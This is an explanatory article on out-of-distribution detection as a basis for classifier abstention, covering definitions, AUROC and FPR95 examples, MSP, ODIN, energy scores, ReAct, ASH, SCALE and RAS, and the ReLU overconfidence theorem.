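# Out-of-distribution detection as a basis for model abstention

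## What is out-of-distribution detection, and how would it let a model abstain?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different population than a machine-learning model's training data. A detector scores how unfamiliar each input is, and the system withholds the model's answer when the score is too high. This is a form of abstention, which means declining to answer, whether or not the system passes the input to a person or another system. Researchers developed most of the methods on image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a food classifier that should reject selfies, and a driving system that should alert the driver and hand over control when the scene is unlike anything in its training data.

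### Why a classifier has no output for "neither"

A network trained to tell cats from dogs will label a photograph of an airplane as a cat or a dog, because it has only one output for each of those two classes and predicts whichever class has the larger output. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), who use this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that an airplane may share some of the features that separate cats from dogs, and the network then misclassifies it with confidence.

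Suppose a network classifies pictures as cat, dog or rabbit. It transforms a picture layer by layer, and the numbers it holds just before the output layer are the picture's *features*. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of features, but this example uses two. A photograph of a cat produces the features (2, 1). For each class, the output layer computes a weighted sum of the features, called the class's *logit*. With weights (1, 1) for cat, (1, −1) for dog and (0, 0) for rabbit, the logits are 3, 1 and 0. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Here e³ ≈ 20.09, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁰ = 1 add up to about 23.80, so the probabilities are 84.4% for cat, 11.4% for dog and 4.2% for rabbit.

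Suppose the airplane produces the features (0.5, 1.5). Its logits are then 2, −1 and 0, and their exponentials are 7.39, 0.37 and 1. Dividing by the total of 8.76 gives 84.4% for cat, the same as for the real cat. Softmax probabilities always sum to 100%, so they show only how the classes compare with one another, and the division removes the overall size of the logits. The logits themselves still contain that information, and the two pictures also have different features, so many detectors use logits or features instead of probabilities.

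A classifier could in principle signal ignorance by spreading its probability evenly over the classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, explain that this rarely happens because the exponential function grows so fast that small differences between logits become large differences between probabilities. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top class received an average probability of 91%. Adding a "none of these" class is also hard to do well, because there can be infinitely many out-of-distribution examples and no training set covers them all, as Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) note in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*.

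### What counts as out-of-distribution

The *reference distribution* is the population of inputs that counts as familiar, usually the one that supplied the training data. An input is *in-distribution* (ID) if it comes from the reference distribution and *out-of-distribution* if it comes from a different one. These working definitions do not specify how different the other distribution has to be.

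In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for comparing detectors, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) say that earlier work, including the theoretical papers, had never defined what makes a distribution out-of-distribution (OOD), and they offer a definition. It compares distributions over pairs of an input and its correct label. A new distribution is OOD if, for every share below 100%, such as 99.9%, there is a region that contains more than that share of the new distribution's probability and has zero probability under the reference distribution. In their example, the reference distribution is a collection of labelled animal pictures, where a photograph of a car with the label "car" has probability zero.

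This definition is very strict, because a quantity smaller than every positive number is zero, so the two distributions must have practically nothing in common. Two bell curves whose centres are ten standard deviations apart would not be OOD with respect to each other, because each has nonzero probability density everywhere. New classes satisfy the definition easily, but only because it includes the labels. A wolf that looks just like a husky qualifies, since that picture paired with the label "wolf" never occurs among cats and dogs. The detector, however, receives the picture without the label, so some members of a distribution that is OOD by definition can be impossible to pick out by appearance.

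The definition also covers more than its proposers want a detector to flag. Pencil sketches of cats and dogs have probability zero in a reference distribution of only photographs, so the definition counts them as OOD. But for classification, Zhang and colleagues call an image OOD only if its true class is missing from the classifier's list, so they treat images that differ only in style, like these sketches, as in-distribution.

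### Kinds of shift, and the difference from anomaly detection

An input can differ from the training data in two ways. A *semantic shift* changes what the input is about, for example to a class the model never learned. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a bicycle shown to a system with no bicycle category. A *covariate shift* changes how inputs look or read while the correct labels stay within the known set, as with blurred photographs, cartoon versions, or scans from another hospital's machine. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines it more formally as a change in the distribution of inputs but not in the distribution of labels given the input. The two shifts can occur together, as in a pencil sketch of an airplane given to a model trained on photographs that include no airplanes.

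Most research on OOD detection targets semantic shift, because every answer the cat-dog classifier can give for an airplane is wrong, while a blurred dog still has a right answer that a good classifier should find. Yang and colleagues allow for exceptions in medical imaging, privacy-sensitive uses and game-playing systems built for a single environment. In these cases, the operator may want answers only for inputs from exactly the training distribution, in which case the model should reject inputs with covariate shift too. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest describing the task more broadly, as detecting inputs to which the model cannot, or should not, generalise.

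OOD inputs are called *near-OOD* if they closely resemble the familiar ones and *far-OOD* if they hardly do. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues use two other collections of object photographs (CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet) as near-OOD, and handwritten digits, house numbers, surface textures and scenery as far-OOD. Near-OOD inputs can be very similar to familiar ones. CIFAR-10 has a class for trucks, and *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) mentions that CIFAR-100 has a separate class for pickup trucks, which a detector is supposed to reject on the CIFAR-10 benchmark. For ImageNet-1K, a much larger collection with a thousand varied classes, Zhang and colleagues found it hard to sort other datasets by meaning, so they sorted them by how well existing detectors performed on them.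 "Near" on that benchmark therefore partly means "difficult for current methods", and the grouping partly explains any lower average score on near-OOD data there.

*Anomaly detection* is an older, related task that also flags unusual inputs but treats everything normal as one group. For example, a system that inspects parts on an assembly line has to separate sound parts from defective ones but need not sort the sound ones further. An OOD detector, by contrast, works with a classifier that must still tell its known classes apart. Li and colleagues add that an anomaly may be a rare member of the familiar population. A hairless cat is unusual, but it can come from the same distribution as other cats, and its correct label is one of the known classes. In *outlier detection*, as Yang and colleagues use the term, the whole dataset is available at once and the aim is to find items that do not fit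 the majority, for instance to clean the data before training. Authors use these terms loosely, and some use them interchangeably.

### From a score to an abstention

A detector assigns each input a single *detector score*. Some methods give higher scores to familiar inputs and others to unfamiliar ones. Negating the score converts between the two, and from here on a higher score means a more anomalous input. The decision rule has one parameter, the threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the system accepts the input and returns the classifier's label; otherwise it abstains.

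*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that can abstain as a predictor combined with a rejector, which together output either a label or a special rejection symbol. The two parts can be connected in several ways. A separate rejector filters inputs before they reach the predictor. It works with any predictor and saves computation on the inputs it rejects, but it has no information about where the predictor tends to go wrong. A dependent rejector uses the predictor's output or internal values, so engineers can add it to a finished model, but its quality depends heavily on the quality of those values. *Post-hoc* detectors, which work on a finished classifier without retraining it, are often of this dependent type and compute their scores from the classifier's probabilities, logits or features.

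The threshold controls the tradeoff between answering and abstaining. A common choice is the value at which the system accepts 95% of held-out familiar inputs. Finding that value requires no OOD examples, which helps because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar inputs the system will receive. But it fixes only how often the system declines familiar inputs. How many unfamiliar inputs the system accepts depends on the detector and on what those inputs are.

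Rejecting an input also leaves open what the system should do next. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers usually assume the classifier refrains from predicting, or at least that the flag marks its prediction as unreliable. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* points out that the right response depends on the shift, which may call for cleaning a noisy image, discarding the input, or retraining the model.

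### Measuring a detector by hand

Suppose a detector for the cat-dog classifier scores ten pictures, five familiar and five not. The scores are invented.

| Picture | Group | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cat on a sofa | ID | 0.05 |
| Dog on a lawn | ID | 0.10 |
| Cat from the side | ID | 0.20 |
| Dog in snow | ID | 0.25 |
| Wolf | near-OOD | 0.30 |
| Fox | near-OOD | 0.45 |
| Dog half hidden by a fence | ID | 0.60 |
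| Truck | far-OOD | 0.70 |
| Airplane | far-OOD | 0.80 |
| Handwritten digit | far-OOD | 0.95 |

With the threshold at 0.40, the system labels four of the five familiar pictures (80%) and one of the five unfamiliar ones (20%), and abstains on the other five. The unfamiliar picture it labels is the wolf, and that label is necessarily wrong. It also abstains on the dog behind the fence, although the classifier might well have labelled that picture correctly.

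The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the detector's performance without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the share of correct detections against the share of false alarms as the threshold moves. Hendrycks and Gimpel also describe the AUROC more simply, as the probability that a random OOD input gets a more anomalous score than a random ID input. With five pictures in each group, there are 25 pairs. The wolf and the fox each score higher than four of the familiar pictures, and the truck, the airplane and the digit each score higher than all five. That gives 4 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 23 correct pairs and an AUROC of 23/25 = 0.92. A detector that scored at random would get 0.5 on average. The AUROC is 8/10 = 0.80 for the near-OOD pictures alone and 15/15 = 1.00 for the far-OOD ones, so the result depends a good deal on which unfamiliar inputs the tester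 chose.

FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, describes the detector at one threshold. It is the share of OOD inputs that the system wrongly accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. With five familiar pictures, reaching 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold has to be above 0.60. The system then also accepts the wolf and the fox, so the FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%. These two unfamiliar pictures would receive a label despite the detector's high AUROC of 0.92.

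Papers differ on which group they call "positive", and this changes the FPR95. Liang and colleagues count ID inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich count OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. In the example, catching all five unfamiliar pictures requires a threshold no higher than 0.30. Only the dog behind the fence then raises a false alarm, so the same ten scores give an FPR95 of 20% instead of 40%. Zhang and colleagues also count OOD inputs as positive, while the survey by Yang and colleagues counts normal inputs as positive. The AUROC is the same either way, as Hendrycks and Gimpel show. From here on, FPR95 means the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs.

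Neither number depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 pictures are OOD and the threshold of 0.40 performs as it did in the table. The system would abstain on 8 of the 10 and on 198 of the 990 familiar pictures, so fewer than 4% of its abstentions would be on unfamiliar pictures. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that the AUROC is not ideal when the groups differ greatly in size, and also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on the proportions.

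### Where the problem came from

The idea that a classifier should sometimes decline to answer is much older than deep learning. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, trace it to papers by C. K. Chow from 1957 and 1970. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and an abstention carries a penalty of c. If the most probable class has probability p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so abstaining is better when 1 − p exceeds c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of c = 0.2, in which the classifier answers only if one of its two classes has a probability above 0.8.

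Chow's rule is optimal when the model's probabilities are right. If a model was trained only on pictures of cats and dogs, there is no reason to expect its probabilities to be right for an airplane, because the training pictures do not determine how probable "cat" is for an airplane. Hendrickx and colleagues therefore separate *ambiguity rejection*, for inputs in a region where the model cannot recover the correct answer, from *novelty rejection*, for inputs too dissimilar to the training examples. Dubuisson and Masson wrote about novelty rejection in 1993, calling it distance rejection.

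Conformal prediction, a statistical method that returns a set of labels instead of a single one, can distinguish ambiguous inputs from novel ones. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues apply it to two-class problems. For each possible label, the method computes what fraction of the examples are at least as strange as the new input would be under that label, and it keeps the label if the fraction exceeds a chosen level. The input is ambiguous if both labels remain and novel if neither does. The empty set thus lets the method answer "neither", which an ordinary classifier cannot do. The method's guarantee on its error rate assumes that all orderings of the examples are equally probable, which is no longer true once inputs start to arrive from another distribution.

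*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) traces current research to novelty detection, citing Markou and Singh (2003), and to open-set recognition, citing Scheirer and colleagues (2013). Open-set recognition is the task of classifying known classes while rejecting inputs from classes absent in training. Zhang and colleagues consider its goal essentially the same as that of OOD detection, but the two communities built separate benchmarks and often did not compare their methods.

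The deep-learning literature begins with a paper that Hendrycks and Gimpel released in 2016 and presented at a conference in 2017. Yang and colleagues date the term "OOD detection" to 2017. Hendrycks and Gimpel set out test tasks in vision, language and speech, and proposed a first detector that needs no retraining. It uses the probability a classifier gives its top class, called the *maximum softmax probability*.

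## How well does a model's own confidence reveal unfamiliar inputs?

A classifier usually gives its top class a lower probability on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, even when the probability is high on both. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) detector uses this difference by scoring each input as one minus its top probability. Later methods use the logits instead of the probabilities, or alter the features before computing the logits.

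### The probability of the top class

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the MSP on two tasks. The first was to detect familiar inputs that the classifier had labelled wrongly. The AUROC was 0.97 for a classifier of handwritten digits, 0.93 for CIFAR-10 and 0.87 for CIFAR-100. The second was to detect inputs from a different dataset. With CIFAR-10 as the reference distribution, the AUROC was 0.95 for photographs of scenes and 0.97 for random noise.

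The CIFAR-10 classifier's probabilities were misleadingly high, averaging 80% on its wrong answers and 72% on scene photographs, which belong to none of its classes. The detector still works because it only requires familiar inputs to score higher than these. Confidence also does not fall steadily as inputs become stranger. The CIFAR-100 classifier was more confident about noise (77% on average) than about scenes (56%).

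The results on text were more mixed. A classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative distinguished them from product reviews with an AUROC of 0.95. A classifier trained on 15 newsgroup subjects distinguished them from five others with an AUROC of 0.75. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, the AUROC was 0.80 for words from tweets but only 0.61 for words from blogs, where the tagger's average confidence was 93%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the difference to the blogs' style, which is closer to newspaper prose.

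A low MSP can indicate either an error or an unfamiliar input, but it does not show which. For example, a classifier trained on cats and dogs can give the same score to an airplane as to a familiar kind of picture that falls halfway between the two classes. Critics of these detectors consider this confusion fundamental. The MSP nevertheless remained a standard point of comparison, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as a general-purpose baseline that was not trivial to beat.

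### ODIN: temperature and a small change to the input

ODIN, the detector that Liang and colleagues proposed in 2017, still uses the top softmax probability but adds two steps to widen the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

The first step is *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by a number T before the softmax. Suppose a photograph of a dog has the logits 10 for dog, 8 for cat and 0 for truck, and an unfamiliar picture has the logits 5, 2 and 2. The ordinary softmax gives the dog a top probability of 88.1% and the unfamiliar picture 90.9%, so the MSP ranks them in the wrong order. With T = 10, the top probabilities are 45.7% and 40.3%, and the order is correct. With T = 1,000, they are 33.47% and 33.40%. The difference is small, but the detector uses only the order, which is still correct.

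To see why, let *gᵢ* be the gap between the top logit and the logit of class *i*. The top probability is then 1 / Σ exp(−*gᵢ*/T), and for large T each term in the sum is approximately 1 − *gᵢ*/T + *gᵢ*²/(2T²). Larger average gaps raise the top probability, while the squared term lowers it. As T grows, the squared term shrinks faster, so the average gap determines which input has the higher top probability. In the example, the average gap is 6 for the dog and 3 for the unfamiliar picture. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. For a dog image, the dog logit was close to the cat logit but far above the truck logit, whereas an unfamiliar image could have one high logit and a cluster of similar lower ones. Raising T above about 100 made little further difference. The LogitGap method in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) skips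 the softmax and uses the average gap as the score.

The second step moves every pixel of the input by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the top probability. To find that direction, the system computes how the logarithm of the top probability would respond to a change in each pixel. It then runs the network on the changed image and uses the new top probability. This reverses a well-known kind of attack, which alters pixels to lower the probability of the correct class. The probability tends to rise more for familiar images because it is more sensitive to their pixels, so two images that started with equal scores can end up with different ones. If ε is too large, the computed responses no longer accurately predict how the probability will change, and detection gets worse.

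For one network trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN reduced the FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% with cropped Tiny ImageNet images as the unfamiliar inputs. But Liang and colleagues tuned T and ε separately for each unfamiliar dataset, choosing the values that gave the lowest FPR95 on 1,000 of its images and testing on the rest. They report that the choice of tuning images appeared to matter little. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) considered such tuning too lenient and excluded methods that depend on it from their comparison in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*.

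ODIN also helped little when the unfamiliar classes resembled the familiar ones. When Liang and colleagues trained a network on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and used the other 20 as unfamiliar inputs, ODIN reduced the FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

### Scores that keep the size of the logits

Two inputs with the logits (10, 2, 1) and (3, −5, −6) both get a top softmax probability of about 0.9995. The second set is the first with 7 subtracted from each number. This divides every exponential by e⁷, a factor that cancels when the softmax divides by the total. Temperature scaling cannot separate the inputs either, because the top logit exceeds the other two by 8 and 9 in both cases.

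The simplest score that separates them is the *maximum logit*, max *fₖ*(x), where *fₖ*(x) is the logit of class *k* for input x. It is 10 for the first input and 3 for the second, and its negative is the detector score. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed it for classifiers with hundreds of classes, many of them similar. A familiar picture with the logits (12, 12, 0) fits two classes equally well, so its top probability is only 50% and it looks suspicious under the MSP, but its maximum logit is still high.

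On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are fairly distinct, the change made almost no difference to the average AUROC, which was 0.901 for the MSP and 0.902 for the maximum logit. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, the average rose from 0.76 to 0.86. Much of that gain came from easy cases such as computer-generated blobs, for which the AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98. For photographs of 69 other kinds of scene, it rose only from 0.61 to 0.64.

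The *energy score* uses all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input as

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(*fₖ*(x)).

The energy score here is log Σₖ exp(*fₖ*(x)), the negative of this quantity, and is high for familiar inputs. For the logits (10, 2, 1), the exponentials are 22,026.5, 7.4 and 2.7. They add up to about 22,036.6, and the natural logarithm of that sum gives a score of about 10.0005. For (3, −5, −6), the sum is about 20.095 and the score is about 3.0005. The energy score is always at least as high as the maximum logit, and the two are nearly equal when one class stands out, because the largest logit then dominates the sum.

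The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Both tend to be high for familiar inputs, so the subtraction removes most of what they have in common. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a familiar object from CIFAR-10 and an unfamiliar picture of a house number. The top probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, but the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

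In Liu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, averaged over six unfamiliar datasets, the energy score reduced the FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell for two of the six datasets. The improvement was therefore concentrated near the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. Unlike ODIN, the energy score needs no tuning, and Liu and colleagues found that raising the temperature made detection worse.

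More recent comparisons do not show that the energy score consistently outperforms ODIN. In *Catalyst*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) report an FPR95 on CIFAR-10 of 29.0% for ODIN and 35.5% for the energy score with one network. On ImageNet, with ResNet-50, the FPR95 was 56.5% for ODIN, 57.5% for the energy score and 64.8% for the MSP.

### Does the energy score measure how probable an input is?

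Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for preferring the energy score. They describe it as aligned with the *density* of the inputs, meaning how much probability the reference distribution places around a given input. A score that measured density would directly measure unfamiliarity.

The argument builds on Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. They use a classifier's logits to define a joint density over inputs x and labels y:

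p(x, y) = exp(*f*ᵧ(x)) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Summing over the labels gives p(x) = Σₖ exp(*fₖ*(x)) / Z, so log p(x) equals the energy score minus log Z. Since Z is the same for every input, ranking inputs by energy score is the same as ranking them by p(x).

But this p(x) need not resemble the density of the training data. Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary training connects the two. Each training step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others, and they conclude that this raises the energy score of familiar inputs overall.

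But ordinary training depends only on the softmax probabilities, which stay the same when the same amount is added to all of an input's logits. Suppose one network gives a familiar picture the logits (10, 2, 1) and an unfamiliar picture (3, −5, −6). A second network could give the familiar picture logits that are each 7 lower and the unfamiliar picture logits that are each 7 higher. It would have the same probabilities and training loss, but its energy scores would rank the two pictures in the opposite order. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (2024) uses this fact to prove that the energy score does not necessarily reflect the density. Liu and colleagues' claim that the two are "provably aligned" is therefore too strong for a classifier with ordinary training.

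The energy score's success may have a more modest explanation. Training pushes the correct logit up as strongly as it pushes all the others down combined, so it widens the gaps between logits without directly favouring a higher or lower sum. If the sum stays about the same, wider gaps raise the energy score. For example, the logits (0, 0, 0) give 1.1, while (6, −3, −3) give 6.0. A high energy score would then show that the input strongly activates patterns the network learned for telling its classes apart, not that such inputs are common in the training data.

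The experiments also count against the density explanation. Grathwohl and colleagues trained a network both to classify CIFAR-10 images and to model their density. Its density had an AUROC of 0.67 against both house numbers and CIFAR-100, while the same network's MSP reached 0.89 and 0.87. Liu and colleagues obtained 0.91 and 0.87 from the energy score of an ordinary classifier. A score can evidently detect unfamiliar images well without measuring their density, though the first network's density estimate may have been poor.

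Training can also determine the overall level of the logits if its objective includes the energy. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier to give high energy scores to familiar images and low ones to an auxiliary set of unfamiliar images. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that, in the ideal case, the resulting scores rank inputs in the same order as an ideal classifier trained only to tell the two sets apart. The scores therefore depend on the auxiliary images chosen as well as on the familiar ones.

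### Editing the features before computing the score

Another group of post-hoc methods alters the features just before the final layer, computes new logits from them, and applies the unchanged energy formula to those logits. Guglielmo and Masana (2026) compare the main methods and propose a new one in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

*ReAct* is based on the observation that unfamiliar inputs often produce a few abnormally large features, which inflate the logits. It clips every feature at a fixed ceiling, set at a percentile of the feature values that familiar inputs produce.

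*ASH* removes most of an input's features and keeps only the largest. One version leaves the remaining features unchanged, another replaces each with their average, and a third, ASH-S, multiplies them by a factor eʳ. The exponent r is the sum of all the features divided by the sum of the largest ones. *SCALE* multiplies by the same factor but keeps all the features.

Suppose ASH and SCALE treat the top half of an input's features as the largest. If the features are (1, 4, 0, 3), they add up to 8 and the largest two add up to 7, so r = 8/7 and the scaling factor is eʳ ≈ 3.14. The more even features (1.6, 2.4, 1.9, 2.1) also add up to 8, but the largest two add up to only 4.5, so the factor is about 5.92. The factor is therefore larger when activity is spread more evenly across the features, which helps detection if familiar inputs have more even features than unfamiliar ones.

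The table shows what each method does to the first input. The ceiling for ReAct and the reference values for Guglielmo and Masana's Ranked Activation Shift (RAS) are invented.

| Method | Change | Result for (1, 4, 0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Clip at 3 | (1, 3, 0, 3) |
| ASH, pruning only | Set the smaller half to 0 | (0, 4, 0, 3) |
| ASH-S | Prune, then multiply by 3.14 | (0, 12.5, 0, 9.4) |
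| SCALE | Multiply everything by 3.14 | (3.1, 12.5, 0, 9.4) |
| RAS | Replace by rank with 3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 | (1.5, 3.5, 0.5, 2.5) |

These edits can greatly improve detection. In a comparison by Hassan and colleagues on ImageNet with ResNet-50, ReAct reduced the FPR95 of the energy score from 57.5% to 30.8%, ASH to 22.8% and SCALE to 21.9%. Their own method, Catalyst, uses each feature's values before the network averages them over positions in the image. Averaging discards how much the values vary and how high they peak, and Catalyst turns statistics such as these into a multiplier for the score. Combined with ReAct, it reduced the FPR95 to about 17%.

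The gains were smaller for near-OOD inputs. Catalyst was only marginally better than SCALE at distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Hassan and colleagues think this is probably because the two datasets produce very similar features. Methods of this kind cannot separate inputs that the network maps to nearly the same features.

### Why scaling fails on many newer networks

ResNet-50 and the other networks in that comparison are convolutional networks, which apply small pattern detectors across the image. Many such networks *rectify* their features, replacing every negative value with zero. The sum of all the features is then at least as large as the sum of the largest ones, so r is at least 1 and scaling always amplifies.

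Newer networks often leave negative values in the final features. Guglielmo and Masana list ten of the most accurate ImageNet models, and eight of them have negative features. These can cancel positive ones in the total. With the features (4, 3, −3, −5), the total is −1 and the largest two add up to 7, so r is about −0.14 and the factor is 0.87. Scaling now shrinks the features, and its strength depends on how the positive and negative values cancel.

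Guglielmo and Masana tested the methods on ImageNet with five networks. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, which has rectified features, and for ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16, which do not have them. ConvNeXt-B is a modernised convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The figures are AUROCs averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD datasets.

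| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score alone | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| ReAct | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| ASH-S | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| SCALE | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| RAS | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

ASH-S and SCALE were the best methods on ResNet-50. On ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16, the AUROC of ASH-S was far below chance (0.5), so it usually ranked unfamiliar images as more familiar than the familiar ones. SCALE's AUROC fell to 0.65 and 0.69. The energy score alone also did much worse on these networks, so unrectified features cannot be the only problem. Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic had already warned in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) that many detectors lose performance when moved to another architecture.

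Using a rectified network does not guarantee that SCALE will work either. The theory behind SCALE assumes that the average feature value, relative to the spread, is higher for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. Guglielmo and Masana checked four standard pairings of a dataset with a rectified network and found that the assumption failed in three. For CIFAR-10, SCALE reduced the AUROC of the energy score from 0.90 to 0.85.

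RAS avoids these assumptions by using a fixed reference profile. To build it, the system sorts the features of each familiar image by size, then averages the values at each rank across images. For a new input, it replaces each feature with the profile value of the same rank. Every input then has the same set of feature values and differs only in their arrangement, so neither the overall size of the features nor the balance of positive and negative values can affect the score. The new logits depend on which features rank high and on how well that order matches the final layer's weights for each class.

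The profile needs only unlabelled familiar images. Guglielmo and Masana tuned a setting in each of ReAct, ASH and SCALE on unfamiliar images, and they report those methods at their best settings. Even so, RAS had the lowest FPR95 in seven of their eight combinations of dataset and network, and the highest AUROC in five. It left the classifiers' accuracy almost unchanged; ResNet-50's fell from 76.17% to 76.04%.

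On ImageNet with ResNet-50, RAS reduced the overlap between the energy scores of familiar and unfamiliar images by making the scores within each group less spread out. The gap between the groups' average scores narrowed slightly, from about 4.9 to 4.4. The experiments also qualify the reasoning behind ReAct, because unfamiliar images had higher peak features than familiar ones on ImageNet but lower peaks on CIFAR-10. Lowering the features that exceeded the profile and raising those that fell below it each improved the average AUROC when applied alone.

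RAS improved the average but did worse on some datasets. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the AUROC by about 2 percentage points for handwritten digits and 3 for house numbers. On ImageNet, it lowered the AUROC by 0.8 points for SSB-Hard, one of the two near-OOD datasets, but raised it by 3.5 points for the other.

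## Why are neural networks confident far from their training data?

A classifier's confidence depends on the gaps between its logits, and ordinary training does nothing to keep those gaps small for inputs that the training data do not cover. In one common type of network, the gaps grow without limit as an input moves farther in almost any direction. Photographs cannot move far enough for this to explain the network's high confidence on them, because pixel values have a limited range. That confidence comes from the training objective and the features the network learns.

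### Confidence along a straight line

Many networks use the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that such a network's confidence approaches 100% as almost any input is scaled up. The proof covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with average or max pooling. It also covers the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with zero.

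For any given input, each ReLU is either on, passing its number through, or off, returning zero. Within a region of inputs that share the same on-off pattern, the network is linear, meaning that every logit is a fixed weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. A network with finitely many units has finitely many patterns, and so finitely many regions. Each region is convex, so a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

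Now multiply all the values of an input x by a growing factor α. The scaled inputs lie on a ray from the origin. The ray cannot return to a convex region it has left, and there are only finitely many regions, so it eventually enters one that it never leaves. In that last region, the logit of class *k* is

*fₖ*(αx) = α(*vₖ* · x) + *aₖ*,

where *vₖ* is the region's weight vector for the class and *aₖ* is a constant. The class with the largest *vₖ* · x pulls ahead of all the others at a rate proportional to α, while the constants stay the same. The top probability is 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−*gap*)), with one term for each other class. Every gap grows without limit, so every exponential tends to 0 and the probability tends to 1.

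For example, if a two-class network's logit gap is 0.2 times the distance from the origin, its top probability is 0.55 at distance 1, 0.88 at distance 10 and 0.99995 at distance 50. This calculation does not depend on where the training examples lie.

The theorem requires that no two classes have the same weight vector in a region. If two did, the gap between their scores would stop growing, and each one's probability might settle at 50%. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine this in a normally trained network unless its output is constant. The word "almost" allows for exceptions, which are directions in which two classes tie exactly because *vⱼ* · x equals *vₖ* · x. The probability of picking such a direction at random is zero.

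Temperature scaling only moves the effect farther out. With T = 1,000, the network in the example reaches a top probability of 0.99995 at distance 50,000 instead of 50. A rule that abstains when the top probability is low also fails, because the top probability is high far from the data. If the winning logit rises along the ray, the energy score rises too, which wrongly indicates that the input is closer to the training distribution as it moves away.

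### Limits of the theorem

Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, which limits how far an image can be scaled up. Hein and colleagues tested how much this limit matters by multiplying images of random noise until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for a classifier of house numbers. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the permitted range, but after the researchers moved those values back into it, each classifier was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images. The theorem does not guarantee this result, but the same construction evidently produces high confidence on meaningless images with valid pixel values.

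Some networks, including many transformers, normalise the features just before the output layer, which keeps their length roughly fixed. This bounds the logits, so the theorem does not apply, but the bound can still be high. If the features have length 10 and the weight vectors of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, the logit gap can reach 10, which gives a confidence of 99.995%.

### How training enlarges the logits

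Classifiers usually learn by minimising the *cross-entropy* loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If a training picture has the logits (2, 1, 0) and the first class is correct, that class gets a probability of 66.5% and the loss is 0.41. Doubling the logits to (4, 2, 0) raises the probability to 86.7% and reduces the loss to 0.14. Multiplying the original logits by five gives 99.3% and a loss of 0.007. The predicted class is the same each time, so the loss falls without any gain in accuracy.

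Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, attribute overconfidence partly to logit vectors growing longer during training. Once the network classifies a training example correctly, lengthening that example's logit vector always reduces the loss, so training keeps lengthening it. They measured the length and found that it grew for unfamiliar inputs as well as familiar ones.

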